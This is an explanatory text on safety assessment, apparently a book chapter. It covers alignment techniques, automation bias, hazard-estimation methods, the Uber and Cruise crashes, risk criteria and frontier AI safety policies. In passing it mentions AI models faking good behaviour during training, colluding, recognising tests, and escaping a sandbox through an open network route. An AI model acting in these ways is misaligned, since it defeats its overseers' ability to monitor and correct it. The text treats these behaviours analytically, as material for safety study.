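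Training on human or AI feedback rewards a model for answers that a person or another model rates highly. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering is a way to find and change the activity inside a model that is associated with concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into pieces for AI helpers, and developers train a stronger model on the results.

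In the table, "yes" means that the condition might defeat the technique.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | no | no | no | ? | no | yes | yes |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | no |
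| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | no |
| Training on a narrow task causes wider misbehaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

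The three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods share five weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is very risky. They recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, two methods that share only the last weakness in the table. They also find Scientist AI promising, although it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for some time, so companies would have little reason to adopt it.

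The researchers filled in the table by reasoning from published work, without experiments or independent raters, and they call the analysis exploratory. The table and the text disagree in places. For example, the table shows iterated amplification as having no problem with faked good behaviour or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

The number of weaknesses two techniques share doesn't measure how likely they are to fail together. Suppose one pair shares five weaknesses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making both techniques fail, and another pair shares one weakness with a 1 in 5 chance. The second pair is much more likely to fail together. The count also depends on how broadly each weakness is defined. For example, "good behaviour doesn't carry over" is so broad that two techniques could both have this weakness and still fail in different situations.

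Representation engineering gets a "no" for collusion because it doesn't rely on several AI systems. It could therefore serve as a backup if two debaters collude, but only if it can detect or prevent their dishonesty by itself, and the table doesn't show how well it does that. The analysis is more convincing as a warning about the techniques already in use, which rely on the same kind of training and feedback, than as a case for combining debate with representation engineering.

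### When the reviewer has seen the AI's answer

The dispatcher sees the AI's rank before he decides, so he may repeat its mistakes even though he can hear the caller and has years of experience. People tend to accept what an automated system suggests even when other evidence contradicts it, which is called *automation bias*. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as when the dispatcher leaves a call at rank 4 although the caller has mentioned chest pain. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

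Most controlled experiments on whether AI checkers and human reviewers fail independently come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

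These are large effects, but the experiment made errors far more common than a hospital would tolerate. It also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap comes from right suggestions helping. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an experiment with 223 health professionals that compared advice with no advice. Wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without any.

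A trial in lung pathology had much better results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted an erroneous AI answer, to the patient's detriment, in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the rate among the AI's errors was 10%. That rate is more relevant for a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors, and even it leaves out cases that the pathologist would have got wrong without AI.

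The results range from 10% to about 80%, partly because the studies count different things and use different tasks and readers. Experience seems to reduce bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging study of only 20 trainee radiologists, found much less bias among the more advanced trainees, though it used written cases instead of images.

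The estimate of 3.2 delayed responses a year for the emergency service assumes that the dispatcher fails to correct 20% of the 16 errors that get past the second check. That 20% may be too low if it comes from tests in which dispatchers saw calls without a rank. Suppose dispatchers fail to correct 45% of the errors when a low rank appears beside the call (again an invented figure). The service would then have 7.2 delayed responses a year, although neither the software nor the dispatchers had become worse.

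### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path, because its design didn't account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking when its own software was driving, and relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

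The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

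Uber's plan treated the operator as an independent safeguard. But the software's good performance on most of the route made it easier for her to stop paying attention, so the safeguard was weakest when Uber most needed it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. If that is right, telling people to be more careful is unlikely to help for long. The 16 errors a year that reach the dispatchers amount to one in 6,250 calls, so each of the eight dispatchers would see about two a year.

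### Keeping the reviewer independent

One remedy is to have the dispatcher rank each call before he sees the AI's ranking, though he may still change a correct rank afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, then saw AI advice and could revise their estimate. The advice moved them across an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected an error in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgment in 38. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The trial supports using AI but doesn't show that judging first protects people from the AI's errors.

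Judging first also gives the service a record of what the dispatcher thought before and after seeing the model's ranking. At 30 seconds a call, it would take about 830 hours a year, roughly half of one full-time job. Doing it for a random 5% of calls would take much less time but would cover only about two of the ranking model's 40 errors, so it would be useful mainly for measurement.

Planted test cases address the rarity of errors. If the service slips ten wrongly ranked old calls into the queue each week, dispatchers have a reason to keep looking. After a year, or about 520 planted calls, the service could also estimate the dispatchers' miss rate to within about four percentage points. The planted calls should be ones the model itself ranked wrongly, and the software must withdraw them before anyone sends an ambulance. The service would probably leave them out during storms, when it most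 needs to know how dispatchers perform. If dispatchers learn to spot the planted calls, the results become unreliable, as they do when AI models recognise tests.

In this case, giving dispatchers a different source of information matters more than either measure, because the 16 errors that get past the second check all come from text that has lost its key words. If dispatchers only read the text, the service would have close to 16 delayed responses a year instead of 3.2, however careful they were. Dispatchers who play the recording may hear the missing words, such as "can't breathe".

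The new source has to be substantially different. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, built eight versions of a house-price prediction model, each without one of the inputs, and the errors of all eight were still moderately to strongly correlated. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies the idea of a separate source to panels of AI judges that check facts. When a panel accepts a claim of a kind on which its members tend to share errors, the system checks the claim again using outside evidence. The emergency service could do something similar by having the speech-to-text software flag passages transcribed with low confidence, so that dispatchers know which recordings to play.

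Limits on workload have less direct support. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up a correct judgment in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The samples were too small for a firm conclusion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to verify. That is a reason to give dispatchers enough time and to make checking quick, for example with a button that plays the ten seconds around a flagged passage.

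Suppliers may offer explanations of each ranking instead, but these are a weak remedy. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also cites, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and a visual explanation didn't remove the effect. An explanation of a rank would come from the same faulty text as the rank itself, and it might make a wrong rank more persuasive. The service would do better to spend the money on the recordings first and use planted calls to find out whether dispatchers listen to them.

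## Estimating what the analysis has missed

The estimate of 3.2 delayed responses a year leaves out the man with the injured hip and every scenario the assessors didn't list. They can't estimate how often those scenarios occur, but they can work out why scenarios get missed and, with some strong assumptions, roughly how many they missed.

### Three gaps in a list of hazards

Some hazards are missing from the analysis because nobody imagined them. Suppose an emergency service buys a model that ranks calls by urgency and was trained on calls from frightened people. A phone maker then releases an AI assistant that rings the emergency number for its owner and calmly summarises the problem. The model ranks these calls too low because the assistant doesn't sound frightened. The service could hardly have thought of this when it bought the software.

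Assessors leave other hazards out on purpose. The emergency service's assessment may not cover a storm that brings 200 calls an hour, because its stated conditions of use stop at 40. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people while workers were restarting a unit, and the hazard analysis had not considered start-up. Process Improvement Institute, a hazard-analysis consultancy, claims that 70% to 80% of major accidents happen during non-routine operation. It also claims that when its own studies missed something, the client had usually declined to include start-up, shutdown or maintenance, though a consultancy has a reason to blame its clients. Deliberate omissions are at least easy to look for, since a good assessment records what it excludes.

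A hazard can also be listed but scored on a wrong assumption. The service's FMEA table gives the lost location a detection score of 2, assuming the dispatcher would notice an empty field. If the software fills empty fields with the caller's last known address, he won't notice the loss. A more realistic detection score of 9 would then raise the risk priority number from 40 to 180. In one respect this is worse than a missing row, because anyone who looks up the hazard will think someone has dealt with it.

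Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, lists ten reasons why studies of chemical plants miss accidents, and most of them fit one of these gaps. Teams tend to dismiss scenarios they have never experienced as not credible. They copy the analysis of one pipeline to another that looks the same, even though only one has pressure relief. After finding one serious scenario, they may feel finished with that part of the plant and move on. Baybutt doesn't estimate how often any of this happens.

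### Checking old analyses against accidents

One way to measure what analyses miss is to compare them with accidents. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. They judged which contributing factors each of four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified.

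The methods found 55% overall. They did best on physical equipment (66%) and worse on human actions (49%) and on management and information (33%). Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the plant's state were the hardest to find. If the pattern holds for the emergency service, its list of hazards is probably more complete for the phone link than for what dispatchers believe about the queue.

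However, nobody had carried out these analyses before the incidents. Suokas and Pyy already knew what had happened when they judged what each method would have found, so hindsight probably made some causes look easier to find than they were. Incident reports also contain only the causes that investigators noticed.

In other experiments by Suokas, HAZOP found 89% of the hazards that it was designed to look for and that any of the methods or teams had found. It found 71% of those in accident reports. The 89% figure overstates HAZOP's coverage because it leaves out hazards that everybody missed. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) cites both figures, and also mentions a case in which the analysts missed over 40% of one subsystem's hazards and another in which the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

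Comparisons between methods have a similar problem. In *Results Matter*, MacGregor took oil and gas facilities that had already been studied with HAZOP and analysed them again with a rival method, which follows the flow through the plant and considers the failure of each component in turn. At one facility, HAZOP identified 58 different causes and the rival method 93. At another, the counts were 67 and 119. MacGregor favours the rival method, and a longer list isn't necessarily a better one. In one part of the first facility, HAZOP identified more causes. It also found five that couldn't be identified from the drawings because finding them required the knowledge of operators and maintenance staff.

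The order in which the HAZOP team worked may be the most useful detail. The team listed 23 causes in the first part of that facility, where the rival listed 24, but only two in the last part, where the rival listed ten. MacGregor suggests that the team was tired or short of time. A service that leaves its discussion of software updates until the end of the last day may miss causes in the same way.

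In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) instead compiled a list of flaws in quantitative risk assessments from published criticism, peer reviews and their own experience. The serious omissions they list include human actions, software, organisational failures and operations such as maintenance. They also list the assumption that a system is safe if it behaves as designed, and an assessor who assumed this would miss the man with the injured hip.

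Rae and colleagues don't give a figure for the share of hazards that assessments miss, and they explain why good figures are scarce. If an assessment predicts one accident in a million years, forty years without an accident provide almost no evidence that it was right. In an earlier paper, *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment* (2012), they concluded that it is possible to test whether these assessments do what their users expect, but that good evidence isn't available.

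The published shares range from about half to nearly 90%, mostly for chemical plants, and none transfers directly to an AI system. The service also can't simply ask experienced people how complete its list is. Rae and Alexander (2017) argue in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that expertise is weakest where there is little relevant history and people don't understand the causes well, which fairly describes the unlisted hazards of a new model. The service would do better to collect its own data.

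### Two teams and the hazards they share

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, putting them back and counting the tags in a second catch. Assessors can use the same method, called *capture–recapture*, if two teams search for hazards separately.

Suppose one team at the emergency service finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The first team has found 20 of the second team's 30, or two-thirds. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 40 hazards are two-thirds of the total:

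N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each team found and m is the number they share. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 are missing. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 50 to 70.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. The second assumption is almost certainly false. Suppose the system really has 100 hazards, and 16 are so obvious that both teams find them. Of the other 84, the first team finds 24 and the second finds 14. If they find these independently, they will have 84 × (24/84) × (14/84) = 4 of them in common. The first team then has 16 + 24 = 40 hazards, the second has 16 + 14 = 30, and they share 16 + 4 = 20.

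The counts are the same as before, but 50 hazards are now missing instead of 10. Obvious hazards make the overlap large, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are. Similarly, Eckhardt and Lee's programs failed together because some inputs were harder than others.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team consists of dispatchers and the other of software engineers, each may find hazards that the other would never think of, so the overlap is small. Such teams are still a good choice, because the purpose is to find hazards and the estimate is a by-product.

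Someone also has to decide which hazards are the same. The estimated total is 75, with 21 missing, if a strict reader matches only 16, but it falls to 50, with four missing, if a more generous reader matches 24.

Caseley and colleagues tried the method on real lists. Two contractors were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle, and each kept its own hazard log. Halfway through the assessment phase, one had 46 hazards and the other 40, but only 22 matched, which gives an estimated total of about 84. The logs contained 64 different hazards between them, so about 20 were missing from both. One contractor had left out excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, both ordinary hazards.

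By the end of the phase, the contractors had listed 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of 47. Together they had found 46. Part of the change came from the ministry's decision to drop some optional features. Without those features, the earlier estimate would have been about 68.

The remaining improvement could mean that both teams had become thorough. But they worked from the same requirements, followed the same safety standard and used similar methods, so they may have missed the same hazards. The final estimate of one missing hazard should therefore be treated as a minimum. The contractors also disagreed about the severity of some hazards they had both identified. They gave 23 of the 35 the same severity, but differed by three levels on two, which one contractor rated negligible and the other catastrophic. Caseley and colleagues found that differences in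 design, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials, explained most of the disagreements.

Independence is even harder to arrange for AI systems. Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that published taxonomies of AI risks may give a misleading sense of completeness. If both teams start from the same taxonomy, their lists will overlap for that reason, and the overlap will lower the formula's estimate of how many hazards are missing. Using two language models as the teams would be cheap, but models that make the same mistakes may well overlook the same hazards.

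### The chance that the next incident is new

A service that already has incident records can use the *Good–Turing* method to estimate how often future incidents will be of a kind not in those records. The statistician I. J. Good developed the method from an idea Alan Turing had during their wartime codebreaking.

Suppose the emergency service has recorded 200 incidents and sorted them by type. Most types have occurred several times, but 12 have occurred only once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is then about

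12 / 200 = 6%.

Of the 200 incidents in the records, 12 are each the only one of their type. Each would have surprised someone who had seen the other 199, so surprises make up about 6% of incidents. If another six types have occurred exactly twice, a standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 1% to 11% for that share.

Six medical physicists listed 22 failure modes for their AI adviser, and 11 of these were each listed by only one physicist. That is an average of nearly two per physicist, so a seventh with a similar background would probably have added one or two more.

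Good–Turing doesn't estimate how many unseen types remain or how bad they are. The 6% could be one fairly common type or a thousand rare ones, and the next new type might be a misspelled street name or a week without ambulances. The estimate also depends on how finely the staff divide the types. If they split "wrong rank" into a separate type for each symptom, more types will have occurred only once and the estimate will rise.

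The method also needs records that represent what happens. Ziosi and colleagues say that public databases of AI incidents don't, because many rely on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attract attention over the most frequent or severe ones. The emergency service's own records have a similar gap until its crews can report back.

A more serious problem is that the 6% applies to the next incident only if that incident comes from the same mixture as the last 200. When the supplier replaces the model or people start using phone assistants, the old records partly describe a system that no longer exists.

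The service can watch for this by counting how many recent incidents were of a new type when they happened. At a rate of 6%, it should expect about three in 50, and seven or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If seven of the 50 incidents since an update were of new types, the service should therefore use a rate closer to 14% and rely less on its old list of hazards.

### Perrow and Downer on unforeseeable accidents

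Both estimates assume that more searching would eventually find the missing hazards. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that for some systems no amount of searching would find them all.

Perrow's main example was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Each fault was small, and Perrow thought nobody could have foreseen how they would combine.

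Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, though they may be rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a system with *complex interactions*, parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one event quickly leads to the next and there is little slack in which to intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, so the effects of a mistake there usually have time to fade.

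John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, reached a similar conclusion in a 2011 article subtitled *The Limits of Knowledge and the Sociology of Inevitable Failure*. He described *epistemic accidents*, which happen because engineers hold a reasonable but false belief.

In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 18 feet of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing's engineers had believed that a crack in the skin would stop at a reinforcing strip and open a small flap, which would release the air safely. In the old Aloha aircraft, many tiny cracks around neighbouring rivets joined up instead.

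Downer's argument applies even to systems that are neither complex nor tightly coupled. Every test relies on judgments about which differences between the test and real use matter, and nobody can check all of these judgments. Some will be wrong, and engineers can't tell in advance which. An assessor who assumes that callers will always be people is making such a judgment.

The Aloha accident is less clear-cut than Downer's account may suggest. US investigators put much of the blame on the airline's maintenance programme, which had failed to find the damage. One passenger had noticed a crack while boarding but told nobody. The engineers' belief may have been reasonable, but somebody could have prevented the accident without knowing that the belief was false.

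### Organisations that handle surprises

In the 1980s, a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began to study organisations that seemed to do dangerous work with very few accidents. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. They found that staff constantly looked for small signs of trouble, trained for surprises and, in an emergency, let the person who knew most make decisions, regardless of rank.

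In one well-known story, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until someone found the tool. The next day the sailor received a commendation at a formal ceremony. A dispatcher who reports that he ignored a correct ranking should probably be commended too.

This research shows that organisations can cope with some hazards they haven't listed, but not that they can cope with all of them, partly because the researchers chose organisations with good records. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons. He found many more close calls than the Berkeley group's theory would predict, and he sided with Perrow. A supporter of the group could reply that none of the accidents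 caused a nuclear explosion.

Nancy Leveson rejects both positions. In a 2009 article with three colleagues, she argued that Perrow treats complexity and coupling as fixed properties of an industry, although engineers can reduce both. She also argued that the high-reliability studies chose systems with more slack than they seem to have. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft miles apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake.

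More recently, Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that HAZOP, fault trees, bow-ties and standard probabilistic risk assessment rest on assumptions about accident causation that are no longer complete. On this view, the analysts' methods led them to overlook many of the accidents that look unforeseeable. The Mars Polar Lander accident supports this view, because the false signals from its legs were normal behaviour and nobody had to discover a new phenomenon to foresee them.

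Perrow's theory is hard to test because it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often. He put airliners in the same dangerous category as nuclear plants, yet they have become one of the safest ways to travel. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that this is because aircraft designs change slowly and are flown so much that past accidents have exposed most of the false beliefs behind them. This is discouraging for AI, because a popular model gets plenty of use but its supplier may replace it before anyone has learned much from its failures.

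Leveson has the better answer to anyone who concludes that looking for hazards is pointless. Her approach, STPA, also makes some missing scenarios matter less. It is much easier to list three hazards completely than 300 causes, and an unlisted cause may still lead to a listed hazard. The phone assistant, for example, is on nobody's list, but it leads to a life-threatening call waiting behind less urgent ones, which is a listed hazard. A safeguard that moves such calls up the queue could work whatever the cause.

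However, Downer's objection still applies to the safeguard, which works only if the engineers are right about how the service would recognise such a call. A better method can't guarantee that they are right.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but also hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

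Cruise later commissioned an investigation, which found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. The designers wanted the car to leave the traffic lane after such a collision, which is sensible when two cars have scraped each other but was disastrous here because someone was under the car. The investigators thought an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

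The car safety standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a broken part, for example because a sensor can't detect objects well enough or the designers didn't allow for a situation. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. Developers are meant to reduce both the known and the unknown unsafe scenarios. They deal with known ones by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown ones with varied tests and road driving, so that they can deal with those too.

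The scheme gives developers a reason to keep searching after they have dealt with every listed hazard, but it doesn't measure the size of the unknown unsafe group. Cruise later told regulators that a similar crash might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had by then driven roughly five million miles without a human driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance was between about 5% and 39%, so a record with no such crashes would have been weak evidence of safety, as the rule of three suggests.

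The Cruise crash looks more like the result of a wrong assumption about a listed hazard than of a hazard nobody listed. The engineers had certainly thought about what the car should do after a collision, and their plan assumed that it could tell one kind of collision from another. But it is hard to tell from outside, and perhaps nobody at Cruise had imagined a person under the car.

The crash also shows the danger of ending a scenario at the first harm. An event tree that stops at "car hits pedestrian" has no branch for what the car does next. Similarly, the emergency service's trees end when an ambulance leaves late. If the software removes the call from the queue when the ambulance leaves, and the ambulance then breaks down, the patient could be left waiting with no ambulance on the way.

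### Safeguards against hazards nobody has listed

A rule requiring the car to stay still after any contact until a person has looked might have prevented the second injury. The car wouldn't need to recognise what it had hit. The rule carries some risk, because a stationary car can block a fire engine or stand on a railway crossing. But rules like this work for a whole class of causes, including ones no assessor has thought of. The emergency service could use several such rules.

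**Narrow permissions.** The service can allow the ranking model to reorder the queue but block it from closing calls, sending ambulances or reading old records. The model then can't do those things directly, whatever goes wrong inside it. But the system needs some dangerous powers to do its job, and a model that can only reorder the queue can still leave a dying patient at the bottom. Permissions may also be wider than the operators think, as in the tests where AI agents found an open network route out of their sandbox.

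**Staged release.** A new version could rank 5% of calls for the first month while the old version ranks the rest. That is about 420 calls, so any common fault should show up while it affects few people. But only about eight of those calls would involve life-threatening emergencies, and a fault that affects one call in 10,000 would have only a 4% chance of appearing. Some hazards emerge only at full scale, and running two versions in one queue may create a new hazard if they rank the same symptoms differently.

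**Reversible actions.** If the service's staff can switch back to the old model within minutes, they can stop the harm before they understand the fault. An agent that tidies files can move them to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them. Reversal helps only if someone notices the fault in time and the harm can be undone. A dispatcher can't recover the ten minutes an ambulance spent driving the wrong way, and nobody can take back an address that the system has leaked to a violent man.

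**Margins.** The service could keep one more ambulance free than its forecasts require. It could also phone every caller who has waited ten minutes. This was one of the remedies for the man with the injured hip, and it would also catch many of the patients whose phone assistants had described their condition too calmly. If 15% of callers wait that long and each call takes a minute (invented figures), the calls would take 250 hours a year.

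It is hard to know how large a margin should be. NASA's later estimate of the risk of the first Shuttle flight was about 11 times one of the earlier predictions, but nothing suggests that 11 is the right factor for an emergency service. A margin may also be useless if it is added to the wrong forecast, as happened with Fukushima's tsunami defences. Managers may also cut a margin that seems to be doing nothing, and a spare ambulance is an obvious target for budget cuts.

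**General anomaly detection.** Software can flag anything that differs from the usual pattern without identifying the fault. It might alert a supervisor when the share of top-ranked calls leaves the range of 3% to 7%, or pick out the 1% of calls whose text least resembles earlier ones. That 1% would be about 1,000 calls a year, or three a day, so someone could review them all. The phone assistant's oddly tidy summaries might well be among them.

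But unusual calls are often harmless, and a dangerous call may not stand out. The second call about the man with the injured hip would have looked ordinary, because people report every day that someone has stopped responding. A fault that was there from the start is even harder to detect, because the software will have learned it as normal. The monitors on the financial audit agent had a similar problem. To find such a fault, the service has to compare the ranks with something outside the software, such as what the crews find when they arrive.

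## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The emergency service currently delays about 3.2 life-threatening calls a year because they are ranked wrongly. A manager who sees that figure might decide that anything under four is acceptable. If the estimate had been five, she might have chosen six. To prevent this, the service has to set its limit before it receives the estimate, and specify which events count, over what period, and how sure the assessors must be.

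Regulators in other industries use numerical targets, a duty to keep reducing risk while the cost is reasonable, and fixed design rules. The same system can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### A numerical target

Aviation regulators want each *catastrophic failure condition*, one that would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft, to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The number comes from a rough calculation. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs were supposed to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. The regulators then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate. They allow less severe failures to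 occur more often.

Suppose the emergency service sets a limit of one delayed response a year. Of the designs compared earlier, only the one with both a text check and an audio check passes, at 0.48 a year. But that figure covers only wrong ranks. If the service divides its limit equally among four kinds of scenario, including patients who get worse while they wait, each gets 0.25 and the design fails. Adding the better speech-to-text software would reduce the figure to 8 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.24, which just passes.

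Only the best estimate meets the limit, though. If 0.24 is as uncertain as the original 0.4 was, the true figure could easily be 0.5. The service should therefore decide in advance whether the best estimate or the top of the range has to meet the limit.

An average can also hide who bears the risk. Callers with the mis-transcribed accent make about 20 life-threatening calls a year, and the software garbles ten of them. If the model ranks all ten too low, these callers suffer about two of the 3.2 delays in the present design. About one in ten of their life-threatening calls is then delayed, compared with about one in 1,650 for everyone else. Setting a limit for each group of callers, and not only for the total, would expose this difference.

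Aviation regulators require a stricter development process for software whose errors could have worse results. They don't ask manufacturers to prove that the software has a failure rate of one in a billion, which no test could do. An AI supplier who cites that rate should also expect questions about whether it followed a comparable development process.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law instead requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a duty that engineers call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The courts explained the test in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

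Suppose the emergency service values preventing a death at £2 million, roughly the figure British government departments use. The other costs here are invented. The better speech-to-text software prevents 1.6 delays a year and therefore 0.16 deaths, a benefit worth £320,000 a year. If the software costs £100,000 a year, the service has to buy it.

Adding the audio check afterwards prevents another 1.36 delays, worth £272,000. Suppose it costs £400,000 a year, including the time dispatchers spend on false alarms. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But a cost 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the duty would probably require the audio check as well. If the check cost £4 million a year, the service could refuse. Between those figures the answer is open to dispute, because neither the courts nor the regulator has fixed a ratio.

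The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published rough boundaries in 2001. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. If the emergency service covers 320,000 people, its 0.32 deaths a year amount to a risk of 1 in a million per person. For people who call about a life-threatening emergency, the risk is 1 in 6,250. The second figure seems more relevant to someone having a heart attack, but the choice of denominator is not a technical matter, and the service should make it openly.

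ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") has an advantage over a target because it requires an organisation to make cheap improvements even after the target has been met. But it covers only the precautions somebody has thought of, so an organisation can call its risk ALARP simply because it has stopped looking for more.

### No single failure

Aviation regulators combine their numerical limit with a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure is. The emergency service could adopt a similar rule that no single failure may leave a life-threatening call waiting behind less urgent ones.

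If key words are lost, both the ranking model and the text check fail, so the present design passes only if the dispatcher plays the recording. To comply, the service would have to require dispatchers to listen to the recording rather than rely on their habit of doing so.

"No single cause" would also be better wording than "no single failure". When the queue software attached the second call about the man with the injured hip to the old record, nothing failed, so someone reading "no single failure" literally would pass the design.

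This kind of rule needs no probabilities, so it is attractive for AI systems with short track records. But an audio check that caught only one error in ten would satisfy it. The service should probably apply the rule first, then the target, and then consider which further improvements are worth their cost. The rule comes first because a design that fails it must change, whatever the estimate.

### Thresholds for capability

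The companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models base their limits mainly on what a model can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, at which the company must add safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that all three also set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards weren't good enough.

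The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In August 2026 the company announced that it was preparing another version (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Its governance framework of May 2026 explains how its practices fit European and Californian law, but OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

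Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, relies more on published risk reports and plans for future safeguards than earlier versions did. It also drops an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that reaches a "critical capability level".

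None of these documents gives a tolerable level of harm. The emergency service could write a similar rule requiring a second check if the model can reorder the queue without a dispatcher's approval. Under that rule, 0.4 and 3.2 delayed responses a year would be equally acceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does define severe harm, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The lower figures in OpenAI's governance framework, 50 people and $1 billion, come from California law. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, both definitions give a consequence without a likelihood.

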